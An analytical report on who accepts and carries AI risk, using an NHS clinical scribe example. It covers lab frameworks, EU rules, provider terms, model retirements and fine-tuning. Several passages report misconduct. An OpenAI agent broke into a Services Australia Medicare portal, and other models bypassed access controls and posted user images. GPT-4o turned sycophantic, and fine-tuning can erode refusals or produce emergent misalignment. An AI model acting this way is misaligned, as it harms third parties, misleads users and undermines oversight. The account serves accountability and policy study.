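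The agent in the last row is a model that acts by itself, such as by searching websites and running code. A trust might ask one to compare the trust's drug spending with other hospitals'. The trust can restrict which sites the agent may visit and which passwords it has. But the trust can't easily tell how likely the model is to break into a site that blocks it, and has no authority to accept that risk on behalf of the site's owner.

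### How two laboratories accept risk

Model providers already have a step that resembles acceptance under DCB0160. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) is voluntary.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research |
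| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Evidence | Tests that help place the model in a risk tier, and an assessment of the safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on tests, safeguards, remaining risk and benefits |
| Outside check | The company "may" ask external experts | Compulsory in limited circumstances |

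OpenAI first runs tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 would. OpenAI adds a safety margin, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It then considers whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

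The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The scribe's maker could do the same, for instance by stating that its safety case no longer holds if appointments are too short for doctors to read the drafts.

OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. The framework doesn't give a probability of harm above which OpenAI would refuse to deploy, so an outsider can't work out how much risk the company has accepted. The deployment decision rests on what the framework calls "holistic judgment". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

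Anthropic staff draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. The report must include an explanation of why the benefits justify the remaining risk, much as an NHS trust must give one under clause 6.2 when a residual risk stays too high.

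An outside review is required only when the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the decision. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier.

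Unlike the NHS standards, the policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models pose little of what it calls marginal risk, meaning they add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace.

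The marginal-risk argument would be weak for a scribe, because a patient harmed by an omitted allergy is no better off if a rival product omits more. It is stronger for weapons, since an outsider refused by one model can try another. But if every laboratory reasoned this way, each could accept a small addition to the risk and nobody would be responsible for the total. The policy offers some protection against this. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that depends heavily on marginal risk, and the company must still state the absolute risk.

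The two companies meet the first two conditions of the test better than any deployer could, because they can test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. But their estimates have limits. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Except through the law, neither company is accountable to the people an attack would harm. An outside body that could overrule the companies would supply the missing condition, but both frameworks leave the final decision to the company.

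Neither framework covers the wrong dose or the biased triage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Even if all 200 yearly reactions in the earlier illustration were fatal, they would not meet this threshold, because they would happen one at a time in hundreds of practices. The providers formally accept catastrophic risks, but everyday clinical risks pass to the scribe's maker and the trust without a similar decision by the provider.

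### The acceptance step in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for model providers also has a risk acceptance step. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to models with systemic risk. Commitment 4 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) requires a company that signs to specify its criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and then decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. Commitment 5 requires safeguards throughout the model's life to keep the risks acceptable.

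Under the code, as under the NHS standards, the organisation writes its own criteria. Unlike DCB0129, the code requires a provider's top management to accept the residual risk. It also covers development, so a provider may have to stop before there is a product for a deployer to refuse.

Independent evaluators must test the model too. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this only if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. This is a firmer outside check than either laboratory's own framework provides, although the second exemption could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce. A provider can also decline to sign the code and show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

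### What providers' terms pass down

Outside these frameworks, the division of responsibility depends largely on the provider's usage policy and commercial contract. The versions OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2025 had similar provisions. Both companies revise their terms often, so the scribe's maker would have to check the version it has agreed to.

| Term | What it asks of the customer | Is it like a transferred control? |
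|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes medical decisions "without human review" | A person checks the decision | Yes in form |
| Anthropic's condition for high-risk uses, including health care | A qualified professional reviews the output, and the customer discloses the use of AI | Yes in form, but only for output shown to consumers |
| Bans on weapons and hacking | The customer doesn't use the model for these purposes or let others do so | Only in part, because the provider also monitors use |
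| "As is" disclaimers and caps on liability | The customer bears most of the cost of errors | No |
| Indemnities | The provider covers copyright claims, and the customer covers claims that arise from its own misuse | No |

The providers' rules on human review look most like the control that the scribe's maker transfers to the trust. But the providers' published risk analyses don't cover errors in clinical notes, so they don't rely on this review. The rules may still be useful, but the providers have no estimate of how much review reduces the risk or how much time a reviewer needs.

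Anthropic's condition may not apply to the scribe, because it covered output that goes directly to consumers and the scribe's drafts go to doctors. The exclusion makes some sense, since a business customer ought to have its own professionals. But it also means a scribe maker couldn't assume the provider had thought about what those professionals would check.

By contrast, Anthropic enforces its bans on weapons itself. Its safety case for a model depends on detecting violations with its own filters and monitoring and acting on them, not on customers obeying the bans. The customer's promise adds a legal ground for closing the account. This fits the result of the test, since a hospital couldn't have controlled this risk.

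Disclaimers and liability caps change who bears the financial loss, but they don't make patients safer. Both providers' contracts generally limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. A small scribe company that had paid £200,000 in that time could recover at most about that much, while one severe brain injury could cost many times more. The providers' indemnities wouldn't help because they cover copyright claims from publishers, not claims from injured patients.

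### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an organisation that had no contract with OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, broke in, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

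OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

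Services Australia fails every part of the test. It didn't know the agent existed, so it couldn't estimate the risk or refuse it. It could have reduced the danger by fixing the weakness in its portal, but leaving the portal vulnerable didn't mean it had agreed to a break-in. OpenAI had trained the model and was also running it, so the whole risk was OpenAI's to accept, with no separate deployer to share the responsibility.

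OpenAI's governance framework might not have required anyone to consider the breach. It covers models used internally only "in some cases", which involve getting around oversight. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but doesn't include hacking by name. The breach might count as evading the developer's controls or as data theft, but the damage was far below the scale of harm the framework mainly covers.

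That incident was one of many. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises the company's statement that its models had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and posted unwanted material on other people's sites during training and evaluation. Some of OpenAI's own users were also affected. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online. In response to an earlier incident, in which an unreleased model accessed external systems during cyber testing, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of one type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

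An Australian government inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but called the company's later engagement constructive. It recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and six safety and security duties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that these duties would apply to developers of the most advanced models.

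A reporting deadline would fill a gap in both NHS standards. They require each organisation to handle incidents in its own system, on the assumption that the injured person is a patient of the trust. If a trust's agent broke into another hospital's website, neither standard would clearly require anyone to tell that hospital. The deadline would have to run from when the provider should have noticed the incident. Otherwise, the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach would not count.

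### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

The US Department of Defense is a very different customer from a small general practice. The Next Web, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), reports that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began because Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

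The courts disagreed about the response. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

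Anthropic's limits resemble the conditions of use that a manufacturer attaches to its safety case under the NHS standards. If a trust told the scribe's maker that its doctors would not read the drafts, the maker could no longer call the risk acceptable for that customer and could decline the sale. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and also penalised the company.

The Pentagon has a good claim to accept some of these risks. It knows far more than Anthropic about how it would use a weapon, it had no trouble refusing terms it disliked, and it answers to Americans through Congress, elections and the courts. Its claim is weaker for other risks. Only Anthropic can thoroughly examine how the model was trained, so the Pentagon would depend on it to estimate how often a weapon might choose the wrong target. If the weapon killed a civilian abroad by mistake, that person would have had no say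 over either organisation. Surveillance also makes the third condition harder to meet, because people can't hold an agency to account for monitoring they don't know about.

A supporter of the Pentagon could fairly object that Anthropic, an unelected private company, isn't the right judge of national defence, and that a democratic government shouldn't need a supplier's permission for lawful acts. This objection applies to a provider's veto over policy, but it has less force against a warning that the model isn't reliable enough for a particular use. Providers are supposed to pass on that sort of information in a safety case.

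### Whether providers or deployers should carry more

The main argument for giving providers more duties is that only they can test the model thoroughly and repair it. PM&C observes that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks. It also wants regulation to give companies incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. When a provider repairs a model, every customer gets the fix, whereas fifty trusts that each find the same weakness can only work around it. Many deployers also don't do their share, as the missing NHS safety cases show.

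Those who would give deployers more responsibility argue that the harm a model does depends on how people use it. The same summary is harmless in a sales meeting and dangerous in a clinic. The product maker's instructions also affect the error rate, as the GPT-4 experiments showed. A provider responsible for every use might forbid medical ones, or charge so much that small companies couldn't afford to build scribes. Deployers with no responsibility would also have less reason to give doctors time to read what the model writes.

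Supporters of provider duties can answer that a provider can be responsible for its model without being responsible for every use of it. It could run the standard summarising tests proposed earlier, or warn customers about a fault, without knowing anything about a clinic. Opponents can reply that the missing safety cases are a reason to enforce deployers' existing duties and give deployers more safety officers, and that moving those duties to a company that has never seen the hospital wouldn't get the local work done.

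The debate often leaves out downstream developers, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model. These companies can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features, which could defeat rules that bind only the original provider. Regulating them directly also has drawbacks, since they are numerous and varied, and heavy rules could stifle useful products.

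The paper compares three approaches. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly. They could require the original provider to limit the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. Or they could use lighter tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on who is liable for negligence. According to the paper, duties on the original provider will probably be necessary, and direct regulation may also be justified where a downstream developer could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

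That last condition separates the scribe's risks quite well. If the provider keeps control of its weapons filters, the scribe's maker can't switch them off, and there is little reason to make a small health company assess biological threats. But the maker can greatly increase the number of missed allergies just by asking the model for shorter notes. No filter at the provider would prevent this, so the maker needs its own duty, which it already has in England under DCB0129.

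## Model updates, fine-tuning and retirement

DCB0129 requires the scribe's maker to reassess its product after modifying it, but the scribe can also change because the model provider replaces the model, runs it differently or withdraws it. The maker can also change the model's behaviour through the instructions it gives the model or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

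| Change | Who makes it | Who can detect it | Who should reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The provider releases it, and the maker usually decides when to switch | The maker, and the trust if the maker tells it | The maker, then the trust |
| An unannounced change in how the provider runs a version | The provider | The provider through monitoring, or the maker by repeating its tests | The provider, then the maker and trust if notes have got worse |
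| Fine-tuning or new instructions | Usually the maker, sometimes the trust | Whoever made the change | Whoever made it, and the trust in either case |
| Retirement of a version | The provider | Anyone the provider or maker warns | The maker and the trust, before the date |

The NHS scheme is least suited to unannounced changes, because the duty to reassess depends on someone knowing about the modification. An unannounced change alters neither the version name nor the manufacturer's configuration record.

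### Fixed versions, moving names and notice

A maker can request a fixed version of a model or use an alias, a name that the provider assigns to whichever version it currently prefers. In January 2026 Google moved its "latest" alias for the Flash models to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it moved the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A scribe that used the alias would have changed models twice in four months without its maker doing anything. A fixed version is the obvious choice for clinical work, but it is available only until the provider retires it.

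Notice periods differ considerably. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation list and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements.

| Provider | Notice it promises | Recent examples | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months, to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months, to 14 January 2027 | They fail, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
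| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, to 22 January 2027 | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | It announces each date separately | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, to 1 December 2026. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days, to 15 December 2026 | Google sends them to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but its list gives no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google's dates are even harder to plan around. On 18 September 2026 it said its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but it announced the retirement of 2.5 Pro 45 days later. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and by 8 October was redirecting requests for it to its successor.

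Retirement dates can also depend on where the maker buys access. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. Under Google's lifecycle rules for its Vertex AI cloud platform in May 2026, requests for a retired model would typically return an error, and new users would lose access a month before retirement.

For the scribe, returning an error is probably safer than sending requests to a newer model, though the latter suits most software because it keeps the service running. Doctors notice failed requests at once and write their own notes. If the provider reroutes the requests, a model that neither the maker nor the trust has tested starts writing notes, and the doctor's screen may look no different. The unknown queue at Veterans Affairs was dangerous for a similar reason, since the system accepted orders that it couldn't deliver.

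A scribe may also depend on more than one model. OpenAI will withdraw several speech-to-text models, including Whisper, on 26 February 2027, six weeks after it withdraws GPT-4o. A maker that uses Whisper to transcribe and GPT-4o to summarise could replace both together and reassess once. But if the notes then had more omissions, such as missing allergies, the maker would find it harder to tell which new model had caused them.

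### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem came from training. OpenAI trains a model to produce responses that score well on a mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

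Automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results, released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

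OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

OpenAI told customers little about the GPT‑4o update beforehand. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it, and it admits that its release notes lacked detail. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed by a fuller account on 2 May. It promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release.

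This episode resembles the earlier example of the scribe's new note template, where the maker's test counted omissions but did not check whether doctors would catch them. In both cases the tests were sound but did not measure what the update had made worse. A scribe that called a fixed version of GPT-4o over the API would normally have been unaffected, because this update was to ChatGPT. But a doctor who pasted a consultation into ChatGPT that weekend would have used the new model without knowing it.

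### The Claude serving faults of 2025

Staying on one model version would not have avoided the faults that Anthropic described in September 2025. Errors in the systems that run its models made some answers worse, even though Anthropic had not released a new model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality output more often than it should have.

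Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, gives dates for two of the faults in its models' output. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found it had also affected Claude Opus 3. Both businesses using the API and users of Anthropic's own apps received the faulty output.

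According to Anthropic's technical postmortem, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes consistent behaviour harder to achieve.

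Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. It published the dates on 9 September, after fixing both faults, and the postmortem on 17 September. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the causes, so users found at least some of the evidence before the company's monitoring did.

The scribe's maker could watch for such faults by running the same recorded consultations every day, but a fault that affects few requests takes a long time to detect. Suppose the scribe normally drops 1% of the allergies that patients mention, and a fault raises this to 20% in one request out of twenty. The overall rate nearly doubles, to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the maker would still need about 1,000 test consultations that mention an allergy, which would take ten days at 100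 a day.

The provider could help most by telling each customer which of its requests went wrong. In the earlier illustration, 500 practices wrote 10 million notes a year with the same scribe, or about 820,000 in 30 days. If 0.8% of those notes went to the wrong servers, staff would need to recheck about 6,600. Without a list, they would have to choose between rechecking all 820,000 and rechecking none.

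### How fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

The maker might fine-tune a model so that its notes follow the layout hospitals prefer. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new examples are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Both models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the result shows that a customer can weaken safeguards without meaning to.

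Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers had selected the questions, so 20% isn't a rate to expect in normal use. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. Testing only the fine-tuned model's coding would have missed the misalignment.

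An AI scribe fine-tuned on good notes can still learn a bad habit. Many doctors leave a known allergy out of their notes because it's already in the patient's coded allergy list. A model trained on such notes may learn to omit allergies, including one that the patient is mentioning for the first time.

After fine-tuning, the maker therefore has to test both the notes and the safeguards it inherited from the provider. Testing the safeguards matters less for a scribe that only receives transcripts and returns drafts, since few outsiders can send it a request, and more if the maker reuses the model in a chatbot for patients. If the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, its filters may still catch some dangerous requests, but the maker would have to ask the provider whether they do.

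OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with the models they are based on. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A scribe maker with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January. It will have to train a replacement before the 6th, if OpenAI still offers it a suitable model, or reproduce the layout with written instructions. Either way, it will have to test the changed scribe.

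### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

In the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market, so the scribe's maker would be the provider of the scribe. Another company can take over this role by changing the system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains how this works for high-risk systems. A change is a "substantial modification" if it comes after the system is on the market, the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee it, and it does at least one of two things:

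- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight
- it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed

Anyone who makes such a modification becomes the provider of the changed system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk use, as with the dictation tool mentioned earlier, has the same effect.

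It isn't settled whether replacing the underlying model counts as a change that requires a new assessment. Schnurr describes a recruitment tool whose vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The answer depends largely on whether the swap was foreseen in the original assessment. This gives makers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, much as under the FDA's change control plans. Under general EU product guidance, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. That is sensible for a machine with a new guard rail, but the maker of a tool with a new language model can hardly know which aspects are unaffected until it has tested them.

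In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The scoring system's vendor releases an update, covered by its change plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. This is probably not a substantial modification, but the scores now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged ward system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The Act's test applies to one system at a time, and only the hospital can see all four.

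Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in flexible rules. Schnurr calls for official criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on this. The Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

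Under a separate rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative criterion, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set fixed thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

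According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a company above the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Whether computing power tracks risk

Suppose the maker fine-tunes a model on 10,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 20 million tokens in total. Suppose the provider trained the original model on 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes the same computing power in both cases. Fine-tuning then uses 0.0002% of the computing power used in the original training (20 million ÷ 10 trillion). To pass the threshold, the maker would need about 1.7 billion notes.

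| Change | Share of original computing power | Does the modifier become a model provider? | Likely effect on the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker deletes its instruction to list allergies | None | No | Many more omissions |
| The maker fine-tunes on 10,000 notes that rarely mention allergies | 0.0002% | No | Probably more omissions |
| A company spends heavily on teaching the model several new languages | 40% | Yes | Perhaps none in English |

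Computing power is therefore a very poor measure of the scribe's risk. It is little better as a measure of the risk to safeguards, since Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which takes far less computing power than any plausible threshold.

The computing-power criterion is easier to defend than the table suggests. A company can usually estimate how much computing power it has used, but it could argue for years about whether a change in capability was significant. Very large-scale training is also one of the main ways to give a model abilities that the original provider never assessed. A low threshold would burden thousands of small companies with paperwork about models they barely altered. The rule was meant to decide who must document a general-purpose model, not who is responsible for an error such as a missing allergy.

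Some changes are covered by neither EU rule. A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not high-risk, so the test of substantial modification wouldn't apply to it, and the maker's fine-tuning is far too small to make the maker a model provider. DCB0129 handles such changes better because it has no such threshold and requires effort in proportion to the clinical risk. If the maker deleted a single sentence about allergies from the scribe's instructions, it would have to reassess the scribe.

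### When the scribe's model retires

Suppose the scribe drafts its notes with Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own API. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. The scribe's maker and its fifty trusts would have 60 days, including Christmas, to do the following work.

| Party | What it must redo |
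|---|---|
| Model provider | Warn its customers, keep the old version running until the date, and update its documentation. Ideally, it would also publish how the two versions compare on a standard summarising test, but no rule requires this |
| Maker | Run its recorded consultations through the new model, rewrite its instructions where the notes have changed, and retest the second check for allergies. Then update the hazard log, the assessment of third-party products and the configuration record, reissue its safety case report if the risk has changed, and tell every trust |
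| Trust | Read the new report, try mock consultations with its own templates and connected programs, and tell doctors what looks different. Then compare more notes than usual with their transcripts, update its own report, and have its top management accept the new residual risk |

The maker can't assume that a more capable model will write safer notes. Opus 5.5 may follow an instruction to be brief more faithfully than its predecessor, and so omit more passing remarks. It may also write so fluently that doctors check its drafts less carefully. The maker tuned its existing instructions to the old model's behavior, so it has to find out which of them still work.

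The trusts can't finish before the maker does. If the maker takes six weeks, it sends out its report on 4 January, which leaves each trust 18 days. A trust whose clinical safety officer is on leave for the first week of January has 11 days. The maker can help by offering both versions from 4 January and letting each trust switch when it's ready, but after 22 January no trust can stay on the version it assessed.

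What happens if somebody is late depends on who it is:

- If Anthropic publishes little about how the new model differs, the maker can still treat it as a closed box and test it. The work takes longer, but the maker doesn't have to stop.
- If the maker hasn't finished, it can move to another model that it has already tested, or see whether a platform with its own schedule, such as Bedrock, will keep Opus 4.5 for longer. Otherwise the scribe stops working on 22 January, unless the maker releases a version it hasn't finished testing.
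- If a trust hasn't finished, it must either stop using the scribe or let an unassessed model write its notes. It could also restrict the scribe to a few clinics where doctors have time to read every draft, and assess those first.

Withdrawing the scribe is also hazardous, so a trust should plan for the model's retirement before it signs the contract. It could require the maker to pass on a retirement notice within a few days, keep a second model tested and ready, and deliver its report at least 30 days before the old version is retired.

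Switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to the next version, Opus 4.6, could leave the maker and all fifty trusts doing the same work again by the spring. Anthropic guarantees Opus 4.6 only until 5 February 2027, two weeks after Opus 4.5 retires, but guarantees Opus 5.5 until 22 September. The maker will still be tempted to choose Opus 4.6, because the model most like the old one should need the least work.
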